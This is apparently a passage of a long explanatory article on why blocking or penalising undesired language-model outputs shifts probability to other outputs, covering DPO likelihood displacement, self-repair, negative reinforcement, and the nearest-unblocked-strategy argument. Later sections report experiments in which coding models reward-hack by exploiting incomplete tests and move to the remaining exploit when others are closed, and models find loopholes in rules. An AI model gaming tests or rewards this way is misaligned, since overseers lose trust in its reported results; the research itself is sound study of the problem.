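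The instruction also gave the model an alternative topic, which should make a bad substitute less likely. Castricato and colleagues did not test the ban without the alternative, so we can't tell how much the alternative helped.

### Switching off internal features

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to remove an idea from the computation directly. One method uses a second network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. An attribution graph then maps how these features influence each other and the final answer.

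In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used attribution graphs to replace one answer with another in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, they suppressed the features for Indiana and Indianapolis and amplified those for Minnesota and Saint Paul. They did the same for book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

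Removing the old answer was much easier than installing the new one. At the default settings, 63.3% of pairs for state capitals, 66.2% for books, 44.3% for products and 36.3% for paintings lost the original answer without gaining the target. For these pairs, the model produced what the paper calls "generic or incoherent text".

The intervention also amplified the target's features by a factor of 20, so it did not test only the effect of switching features off. Birardi and Paulo found that very strong amplification can disrupt the text. When they adjusted the strength and chose the best combination of features for each pair, the target appeared in 72.8% of pairs for state capitals, compared with 31.4% at the default settings. Some of the incoherence therefore probably came from trying to make the model give a new answer.

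They also repeated the test with randomly chosen features. Each random set had the same number of features in the same layers but left out every feature that their method had linked to a relevant idea.

| Subject | Original answer gone, chosen features | Target appeared, chosen features | Original answer gone, random features | Target appeared, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
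| Books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

The figures are approximate. For books, the original answer reportedly disappeared in 64.4% of pairs but disappeared without the target in 66.2%, which is impossible if both counts use the same criteria. Even so, random features clearly removed the original answer more often than the carefully chosen ones did on three of the four subjects.

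If an undesired answer disappears after someone switches off a set of features, those features may have represented the answer, or switching them off may have damaged the model's ability to answer the question at all. Checking what the model outputs instead helps to distinguish the two, as does switching off a random set of features of the same size for comparison.

Changing internal features can also alter the logits of the whole vocabulary at once, so a continuation that was very unlikely can become the most likely. Banning a single token doesn't carry this risk, because renormalisation keeps the remaining options in the same proportions.

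### When other components compensate

Disabling a smaller part of the network may instead fail to remove the answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off individual attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer would compensate. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. For an operator, this would mean that the unwanted answer comes back through another part of the network, even if the user asks the same question.

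McGrath and colleagues were surprised to find this in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout would have trained the models to work with parts missing. The team also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. If these layers lower it less when the token is already weaker, removing a part of the network that promotes the token would have less effect.

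Birardi and Paulo's interventions probably overcame this kind of compensation because they were so large. One of their experiments on state capitals suppressed an average of about 1,250 features at once. It may be difficult to make an intervention large enough to remove an answer without damaging everything else.

Later work, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), calls this kind of compensation self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related process in models with nothing disabled. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. When the team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly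 in proportion.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as a sequence of proposals, some of which the next layer rejects. This would help explain why researchers who steer a model by amplifying a feature often need extreme settings, since the next layer cancels part of the change. The cancellation could also mislead someone trying to remove an undesired output. They might switch off a feature for it in one layer and see no change in the answer, because the next layer was about to remove that feature anyway.

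## Training a model not to give an answer

Instructions and changes to internal features have to suppress an undesired answer every time the model runs. Training instead changes the model's parameters so that it computes a lower probability for that answer. As with a ban, the lost probability has to go to other answers. But training doesn't distribute it in proportion to their existing probabilities, and even the answer the developers wanted to encourage can become less likely.

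### Two losses

A loss is a number that training reduces by adjusting the parameters. To make a desired token with probability *p* more likely, ordinary training uses the loss −log *p*. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues proposed a counterpart for tokens that a model should avoid, which they called unlikelihood training:

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − *p*)

The unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − *p*), is close to zero when the model gives the unwanted token a low probability *p*, and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Welleck and colleagues used it to reduce repetition, penalising tokens that had already appeared while still training the model on good text. Li and colleagues later extended it to chatbots that copied earlier messages, overused common words or contradicted themselves.

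Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected:

DPO loss = −log σ(β [log(*p*₊ / *r*₊) − log(*p*₋ / *r*₋)])

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the model's current probabilities for the preferred and the rejected answer, and *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the corresponding probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developers choose.

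This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose both start at 40% and all other answers share the remaining 20%. After training, the preferred answer is at 10% and the rejected one at 1%. With β at 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10, because the preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But the preferred answer is only a quarter as likely as it was, and other answers make up 89% of the total. This is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer loses probability to some third answer. Several teams had seen it in practice by 2024, when two papers tried to explain it.

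### The squeezing effect

One explanation comes from the softmax function, in which the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the denominator. Suppose that training takes a single step of size η to lower this log probability for a token with probability *p*. That token's logit falls by η(1 − *p*), and the logit of every other token *i* rises by η*p*ᵢ, so the other tokens that were already likely get a bigger boost.

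The table shows what this does to three answers when η is 1, compared with a ban.

| Answer | Before | Ban on C | Training step against C | Training step against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 66.7% | 71.0% | 43.8% |
| B | 30% | 33.3% | 26.3% | 44.1% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 2.6% | 12.0% |

Banning C keeps A twice as likely as B. The training step penalises only C, but it also lowers B's probability. Softmax multiplies each old probability by the exponential of the change in its logit, then divides by the average of these factors. A has the largest factor, so its probability must rise. B's factor is above 1 but below the average, so its probability falls.

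Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe the "squeezing effect" of training a model not to give an answer. They prove for simple models that the penalised answer always loses probability and the most likely other answer always gains it. The remaining answers tend to lose probability, especially if the model strongly favours one answer and the penalised answer was already rare.

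For small steps, the formulas imply that another answer gains probability exactly when its current probability is above a threshold. The threshold is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, including the penalised one, minus *p*. In the table, the squares add up to 0.46. When C is penalised, the threshold is 0.36, so B loses probability. When A is penalised, the threshold is below zero, so both B and C gain. Penalising a rare answer therefore concentrates the output on the most likely answer, while penalising a common one spreads it over the alternatives.

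Unlikelihood training pushes the logits in the same direction but multiplies the push by *p*/(1 − *p*), which makes it nine times weaker for an answer with a probability of 10%. DPO's push weakens as the gap between the two answers widens, but the rejected answer's low probability alone doesn't weaken it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, therefore attributes squeezing to the uncontrolled push on rejected answers that were already very unlikely, rather than to preference training in general.

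The formulas treat each logit as a number that training can adjust separately. In a real model, all the logits come from the same parameters, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers, including answers to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland saw this even in ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. During training, the models became more likely to answer one question with the preferred answer to a different question from the training set. They suggest that this explains some fabricated answers. It would also be a form of substitution, because the model becomes more likely to give one user a wrong answer that would be right for another.

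### Following the lost probability

To see where the probability goes in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained small open models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples from each of two public collections of preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they regularly measured how likely the model was to give the preferred answer, the rejected answer, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences.

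During DPO, every answer the researchers tracked became less likely. The rejected answer fell fastest, so the gap between it and the preferred answer widened as intended, but the preferred answer fell too. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers went through each preferred answer and recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, where values closer to zero mean more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves by less, from −130 to −90.

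The model had therefore become much more confident in its own first choices, as the squeezing effect predicts, but those choices need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this added confidence could explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after long preference training.

In these experiments, other models or people had written the answers beforehand, so the model being trained would rarely have produced the rejected ones itself. Squeezing is strongest when the rejected answers are this unlikely. Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO is no longer lowering the probability of answers that were already rare.

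They asked ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare answers from models trained with and without the extra step.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate of the extra step, judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extra step made the model slightly worse, as expected from training on rejected answers. After DPO, the model with the extra step was better than the one without it. The size of the gain varied by judge, and with Claude 3 as the judge, there was hardly any difference after two passes.

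### Training for "No" and getting "Yes"

Likelihood displacement does little damage if the probability goes to a paraphrase of the preferred answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that the probability can also go to the opposite answer.

Their simplest test used one prompt at a time. Each contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, the team used DPO to make one reply more likely relative to another. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred reply's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

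| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred reply | Other replies that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% → 27% | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "Sure" |

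When a model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%. This was harmless because the probability moved to tokens such as lowercase "yes", which have the same meaning. The shift was harmful when the preferred and rejected replies meant nearly the same thing.

This matters for safety training because two refusals also mean nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests, and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a public test set. An automatic judge marked each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both answers were the same kind, a separate scoring model chose the preferred one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

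After training, Gemma refused 54.8% of the training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. The models wrote the training answers themselves, so the problem isn't limited to answers from elsewhere. The training data contained only unsafe prompts, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

When the team trained the model separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs of harmful answers, refusals became rarer in both cases, so the pairs of refusals were not the only cause.

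### Why similar answers cause trouble

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to how the network represents the two answers. The running total at the end of the network, called the hidden embedding, is a list of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own list. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results.

Training for "No" over "Never" shifts the hidden embedding by the difference between the lists for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two lists have in common cancels out, and that may include everything that distinguishes "No" from "Yes". In an invented example with two entries per list, "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2). Shifting the hidden embedding by this amount has the following effect:

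| Reply | Change in logit | Probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | +2 | 65% | 46.6% |
| "Never" | −2 | 25% | 0.3% |
| "Yes" | +4 | 10% | 53.0% |

The training made "No" far more likely than "Never", as intended, but the most likely reply is now "Yes". The example leaves out that training a real model also changes the tokens' own lists.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. Add up the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred answer to get *S*₊, and do the same for the rejected answer to get *S*₋. Then:

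CHES = *S*₊ · *S*₋ − *S*₊ · *S*₊

The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation as before. A high score means that the model represents the rejected and preferred answers very similarly, and the theory then predicts more displacement.

The team tested this on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the collections Ren and Sutherland used, choosing groups with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained probability. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement. Two answers can share most of their words and still be safe to train on, which may be why training on Castricato and colleagues' pairs of original and rewritten replies reduced forbidden topics as intended.

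Razin and colleagues propose removing the pairs with high length-adjusted scores. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred answer also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Training on clearly different answers from a range of other models avoided displacement too.

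The filter has to remove most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Discarding 85% of the data may be acceptable for a narrow task like refusing, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether it would harm general training. They also point out that developers have used DPO successfully in many models, so displacement must often be harmless.

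### Whether squeezing causes displacement

The two papers disagree about how much the squeezing effect explains. Ren and Sutherland's mathematical analysis covers one-token answers and holds the hidden embedding fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred answer cannot lose probability in that setting.

The reason is that a DPO step raises the preferred answer's logit, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. It does this because the softmax denominator cancels out of the gap between the two log-probabilities, leaving only the gap between the two logits. In the earlier example, with answers A, B and C at 60%, 30% and 10%, a step against C reduced B to 26.3%. If the step also favours B, B rises to 56.2%.

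So squeezing can't be the whole explanation, and for one-token replies such as "No" and "Never", the similarity of the representations is a better explanation. In longer answers, the two pushes act on different texts once the answers diverge, so they no longer cancel exactly and some squeezing can remain. In the published version of their paper, Ren and Sutherland write that squeezing becomes more complicated with both pushes and several tokens. They say that Razin and colleagues' conclusions agree well with theirs, and they leave the details to later work. They don't dispute the proof, and their measurements still show that the models' top choices gained probability.

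### Learning only from mistakes

Training against wrong answers alone can work well in mathematics, so these results don't mean that developers should always avoid training against bad answers.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two Qwen models on 7,500 maths problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. In one version the team trained only on the correct solutions, making them more likely. In another they used only the wrong ones, making them less likely. They then measured how often the model solved new problems in one attempt and how often at least one of 256 attempts was right. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two test sets, MATH and the 2025 AIME competition:

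| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalising wrong solutions cut the share of wrong answers on MATH from 36.8% to 24.3%, although training never directly rewarded a right one. This method also kept the original model's variety, whereas training on correct solutions narrowed the model to a few approaches and lost others that would have worked. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences at 256 attempts per problem amount to only a few problems.

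Zhu and colleagues explain that the lost probability moves to other solutions the model already considers plausible. The arithmetic is the same as in squeezing, but three features of this set-up make the effect helpful.

The model writes the wrong solutions itself, so training mostly penalises things it is fairly likely to write. The sum of squares in the earlier condition is also the average probability of a sampled answer. If the penalised answer is about that likely, the threshold is near zero, so almost every alternative gains. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the push on a token is also smaller when the token is rare or nearly certain. The smaller push on nearly certain tokens protects ordinary grammar, which appears in both wrong and right solutions.

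If the probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the model will soon write the new one, the checker will catch it, and training will penalise it too. If a developer penalises only a fixed list of bad answers, the new one may not be on the list and so may go unpenalised.

Finally, the model must already be able to produce a good answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems given enough attempts, so there was usually a correct solution for the probability to move to. Zhu and colleagues note that they worked mainly with Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and that other models may respond differently.

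Even here, training with penalties alone noticeably reduced performance after hundreds of steps, while the version that also gave correct solutions a small weight did not. This may be partly because every token in a wrong solution gets the same penalty, including those in correct steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before each update in a related training method. The Antislop study is even more selective, training only on the token where an unwanted phrase begins.

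Wrong solutions from another model can also be useful. *Harnessing Negative Signals* describes fine-tuning a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a stronger model's correct solutions and then training it on both correct and wrong ones. The paper reports better results than with DPO and a score of 83.1% on a set of 500 MATH problems. So training against another model's wrong answers doesn't always lead to harmful squeezing, at least when the training also makes correct answers more likely.

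### Searching for rare failures

Training a model on its own answers penalises a bad output less often as that output becomes rarer. A failure that occurs once in a million answers may never appear in training but will appear regularly in a service that answers billions of queries.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to write bad outputs that the main model might still produce. The second model's target is the main model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(−β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β is a positive constant. This makes low-reward outputs more common in the second model's writing, but outputs the main model would almost never write stay rare.

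At each step, the main model gets ordinary reinforcement learning on its own answers plus a penalty on the bad outputs that the second model has found:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × average log-probability of the bad outputs

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. As the main model improves, the second model's target changes, so the search moves to the failures that are now most likely. Zhao and colleagues chose a training method for the second model that favours covering many kinds of failure over finding one kind repeatedly. This makes substitution harder, because a bad output that gains probability also becomes a more likely target.

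The first test of RePULSe measured whether the total probability of bad outputs falls. DistilGPT2, a very small model, added two tokens to the prompt "This man is a". With so few possible outputs, the exact probability that the model would use any word from a list of mostly swear words could be calculated. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

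Two larger tests used models with 135 million and about one billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts that included attempts to provoke bad answers. RePULSe gave a better balance between average performance and rare bad outputs, although the advantage appeared in the smaller model only at low rates of bad output. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with specially constructed prompts, but that test used only ten prompts.

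In these larger tests, an output counted as bad if its reward fell below a fixed level, and the same reward model guided the training. Failures that the model scored above that level could therefore have increased without showing up in the results. The DistilGPT2 test is stronger here because its word list was separate from the reward, but the test covered only one prompt.

RePULSe penalises rare outputs, and squeezing is strongest when the penalised output is rare. This may not cause trouble here, partly because ordinary training has already made good answers the most likely ones, so squeezing would move probability towards them. This suggests that the method needs a model whose usual behaviour is already acceptable. Zhao and colleagues found that it worked best when training was nearly complete. In settings where the model was still improving quickly, RePULSe fell well behind ordinary training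 that used about the same amount of computation to run twice as many passes.

### When the total gets worse

Whether a penalty helps overall depends on what the model writes instead. In the refund example, the operator doesn't want the model to look up the order, which leaks other customers' addresses, or to deny the request. Suppose the operator trains against one of these actions with a single step of size 1 on the logits.

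| Action | Before | Step against denials | Step against look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 63.7% | 74.2% | 50.7% |
| Escalate the case | 20.2% | 15.2% | 28.3% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 14.2% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Deny the request | 1.9% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Undesired in total | 66% | 75% | 53% |

Training against denials nearly eliminates them but raises the combined rate of denials and leaking look-ups, because squeezing moves probability from the two acceptable actions to the look-up. Training against look-ups raises denials slightly, from 1.9% to 2.2%, but lowers the combined rate. An operator who wants to remove both failures should therefore start with look-ups, which are more common.

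A ban on denials would instead have lowered the total slightly, to 64.9%.

A penalty is most likely to make things worse when the penalised answer is already rare and the model's most likely answer is itself undesired. The risk is also high when preference pairs contain two answers that the model represents in nearly the same way, as with the refusals. A penalty is more likely to help when the model often gives the bad answer, an acceptable alternative is also fairly likely, and training continues to penalise whatever replaces the first answer. Training from written rules can penalise the replacement too if the rules cover it.

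How often a model gives the penalised answer is a poor test of success, because that rate usually falls whether or not the total number of undesired outputs does. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, refusals became rarer even though the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widened as intended. A developer would have to count all undesired outputs before and after training, including those from prompts that were not in the training data.

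## When the system searches for the next permitted option

When an operator bans an answer or trains against it, the probability it loses moves to other answers, whether or not they serve the same purpose. Some systems instead rank their options by how well they meet a goal and choose the best. Chess programs work this way, and reinforcement learning does something similar by favouring high-scoring answers. If a block removes the best option, such a system chooses the second best, which is often very similar.

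*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article that AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, describes this problem. In his account, a system ranks its options by their utility, *U*, and the top option is an undesired one, *X*. The programmers subtract a penalty, *P*, from everything they recognise as *X*. The system now ranks its options by *U* − *P*, and the new top option may be the one most like *X* that *P* does not cover.

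Options that work in similar ways tend to have similar utilities, so the second-best option often resembles the best. Suppose *X* scores 100, a hundred variants of it score between 90 and 99, and the best acceptable option scores 40. If the programmers penalise *X* and 90 of the variants, the system picks the best of the remaining ten. It chooses the acceptable option only when the penalty covers all 101.

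### The example of happiness and drugs

In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. The programmers then add computing power, so the system can consider more options, and it plans to give people heroin. They subtract 100 from the utility of that plan, which starts a cycle where the system finds another plan and the programmers penalize that one too.

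| What the programmers penalise | What the system plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a drug that is not on the list |
| Forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Using machines to do it | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it willingly |
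| Persuading people to use drugs | Helping landladies with the rubbish again |

The last penalty seems to work. But the system keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it, and then it finds a way to make human brains produce extreme amounts of their own opiates. A patch can therefore pass every test and fail later, once the system can consider options it couldn't before.

The system in this story ranks plans only by the happiness they produce, and drugs produce a lot of it. When a plan to give people heroin is blocked, the replacement can use a different drug, such as cocaine (substitution), or still give people heroin but from a machine (recurrence).

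### What the argument requires

The argument applies only if the system searches for whatever meets the same criterion as the blocked option, the range of options is too large and varied for anyone to check completely, and the programmers lack a complete specification of what they want.

Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition. A program penalised for playing in the centre will still look for the next-best square. But there are only nine squares, and at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill them with noughts, crosses and blanks, so the programmers can check every case in advance. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two. No other square is equivalent to the centre, so the programmers can be sure that their definition of "centre" has no gaps.

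Chess has far too many positions to check, but programmers can state exactly what counts as a win, so a good chess program doesn't need an endless list of forbidden moves. Arbital contrasts this with an imaginary early program that, for some reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, the program may move the queen to the left edge instead, because the ban hasn't corrected how it evaluates moves.

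Most human goals are harder to specify than a win at chess. Arbital points out that "poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated. Similarly, "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds simple because the listener already knows a lot about what people consider bad.

Even programming tasks, where software can test the answer, are often incompletely specified. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for program changes that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference solution. With one attempt per task, it found such changes for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1, though more attempts might have found more.

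### Whether a language model searches

A chatbot with a ban list meets the second and third preconditions, since language is rich and nobody can fully specify a good answer. It does not clearly meet the first. When the chatbot in the earlier example said "Melbourne" after the ban on "Sydney", it was not searching for another answer to achieve the same thing.

This makes an incomplete block much more useful against a sampler. If a sampler gives half of its probability to the 101 undesired options from before, shared equally, and the other half to the acceptable option, banning 91 of the undesired options lowers their total share from 50% to 9%. With the same bans, the system that always picks the highest score still gives an undesired output every time.

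But a model that samples text can take part in a search if its prompt gives it a goal. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions. They based 32 of them on real regulations with loopholes that the authorities had later closed by amendment. For these, they gave a model the unamended rules, a role and a scoring scheme, without asking it to look for loopholes. They then measured how many of the amendments matched a loophole the model had found.

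Sampling many strategies from the untrained model matched 53.8% of the amendments, and showing it a growing list of the loopholes it had already used matched 42.8%. Reinforcement learning matched 61.3%, but on the two sets of invented rules it did no better than the best method without training. So a model can find many loopholes without any change to its parameters, although training helped it find more in the real regulations.

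Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an exploitation rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version further trained by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that reports these figures, calls them suggestive because they come from a single model family.

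### When developers close one exploit

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, as with the one that encouraged OpenAI's goblins, and developers have to change it. In other cases the reward is reasonable but the environment has a gap, such as a bug that lets the system skip the task, and developers have to fix the environment.

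Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval war game, is an early example of a system that found successive exploits. It found that damaged warships could swap places with supply ships at the rear. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to slow these swaps. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

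In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The model could cheat in three known ways: returning an object that tests as equal to any expected answer, ending the program early, or adding a settings file that interferes with the tests. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete set and below 10% on a complete set.

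After about 180 training steps, roughly 40% of solutions were hacks. The team then made copies of the model and continued training each one with two of the three exploits closed. They didn't tell the model that anything had changed. Sixty steps later, the results were:

| Exploit left open | Solutions using it |
|---|---|
| Object that equals anything | 61% |
| Settings file | 54% |
| Ending the program early | 49% |

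Hacking was already increasing and levelled off near 65% when all three exploits were open, so the rise above 40% doesn't prove substitution by itself. But if each hack used only one exploit, the average was about 22% per exploit, compared with 55% for the remaining exploit when the other two were closed. That exploit made up 85–91% of the hacks in each copy, so the total hack rate was at least 54%. Closing two of the three exploits may therefore have reduced cheating only a little, if at all.

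Beigi and colleagues planted the exploits themselves, so the experiment does not show how easily a model finds an unknown one, but it does support the argument's third precondition. When the team rewarded another copy of the model according to the complete tests, hacks fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. When they brought back the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The better reward had nearly stopped the cheating, but the model could quickly start again.

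Liu and colleagues tested a longer series of patches. After each round of training, a language model wrote a new rule against every loophole that had just worked. The rules were added to the next prompt, and strategies that broke them earned no reward. In five of the simulated systems, the team continued for 100 rounds, and the model being trained was still finding loopholes at the end. Some later strategies were recurrences, which used the same trick as before while following the wording of the new rules.

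With penalties up to 20 times as large in the scoring scheme, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many. This fits Arbital's argument, because a larger penalty has no effect on options it does not cover.

We can't measure substitution by the number of loopholes alone. A longer search would probably find more even if nobody closed the earlier ones, and that would be discovery rather than substitution. The reward also favoured strategies that beat the previous best score, which encouraged the model to keep looking. Most of the simulated systems reached their highest scores early, so the later loopholes generally scored lower.

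*Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that earned rewards by finding the finished solution instead of writing it. One took it from the project's version history, another from a folder of built files and a third from a parallel copy of the source code. Forbidding the command that displays the history would have left the other two sources available. The developers instead removed all these copies and protected the test files from changes. They report no new exploit afterwards, but a systematic search would give stronger evidence.

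### Christiano's reply

In the discussion under the Arbital article, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, mostly agrees with the argument but draws a different lesson from it. He sees it as a reason to reject any design in which a system maximises an explicitly defined goal and programmers rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties. He thinks people are unlikely to build such systems because they look "totally doomed" for many other reasons too. If people cannot explicitly define what they want, they will need a system that does not maximise an explicit definition.

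Christiano therefore tends to say that he doesn't expect this problem, while Yudkowsky calls it serious, even though they may agree about how it works. Christiano suggests that they differ partly in how they expect developers to behave. He expects reasonable developers to spend most of their time on designs that could work, or that fail for subtle reasons, rather than on trying to fix obviously bad ones.

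Yudkowsky replies that the real disagreement may be about whether advanced systems will choose actions for their consequences, or maximise anything over a rich set of options. He thinks they will. He expects Christiano's counterexample to be approval-directed agents, which are designed to take the actions a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bets that they too will turn out to maximise something once someone works out the details.

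The coding experiments give some support to Yudkowsky's side. Developers do use explicit rewards, such as the share of tests passed, and close exploits one at a time. But these rewards are for narrow tasks where tests measure success fairly well, and a model trained with a reward does not necessarily pursue that reward afterwards. Christiano's objection is strongest for broad goals like human happiness.

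### Whac-A-Mole in image classifiers

A similar pattern appeared earlier in systems that label pictures. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied shortcuts, which are clues that predict the right label in the training pictures but have nothing to do with the object itself. Making a system rely less on one shortcut could make it rely more on another, an effect they named after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

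The team made UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which a classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of the urban cars had an urban background and 95% had an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars had country backgrounds and objects at the same rates. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points when the background was misleading, 11.3 points when the object was, and 68.5 points when both were.

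Li and colleagues then tried four methods for correcting a known shortcut, giving them information about the background only. The loss from a misleading background shrank to 9.8 points or less, but the loss from a misleading object grew to between 13.6 and 36.4 points. When the methods also had information about the object, that loss fell to 6.9 points or less, but accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

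In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) suggests that each clue adds a vote for or against the right label. On this explanation, the classifier need not have turned to the object once it lost the background. Suppose the car's shape has a weight of 3, the background 2 and the object 4. The table shows the total vote for "urban" when the picture contains an urban car, so a positive total gives the right answer.

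| Other clues in the picture | Before correction | Background ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Country background, urban object | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Urban background, country object | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Country background, country object | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

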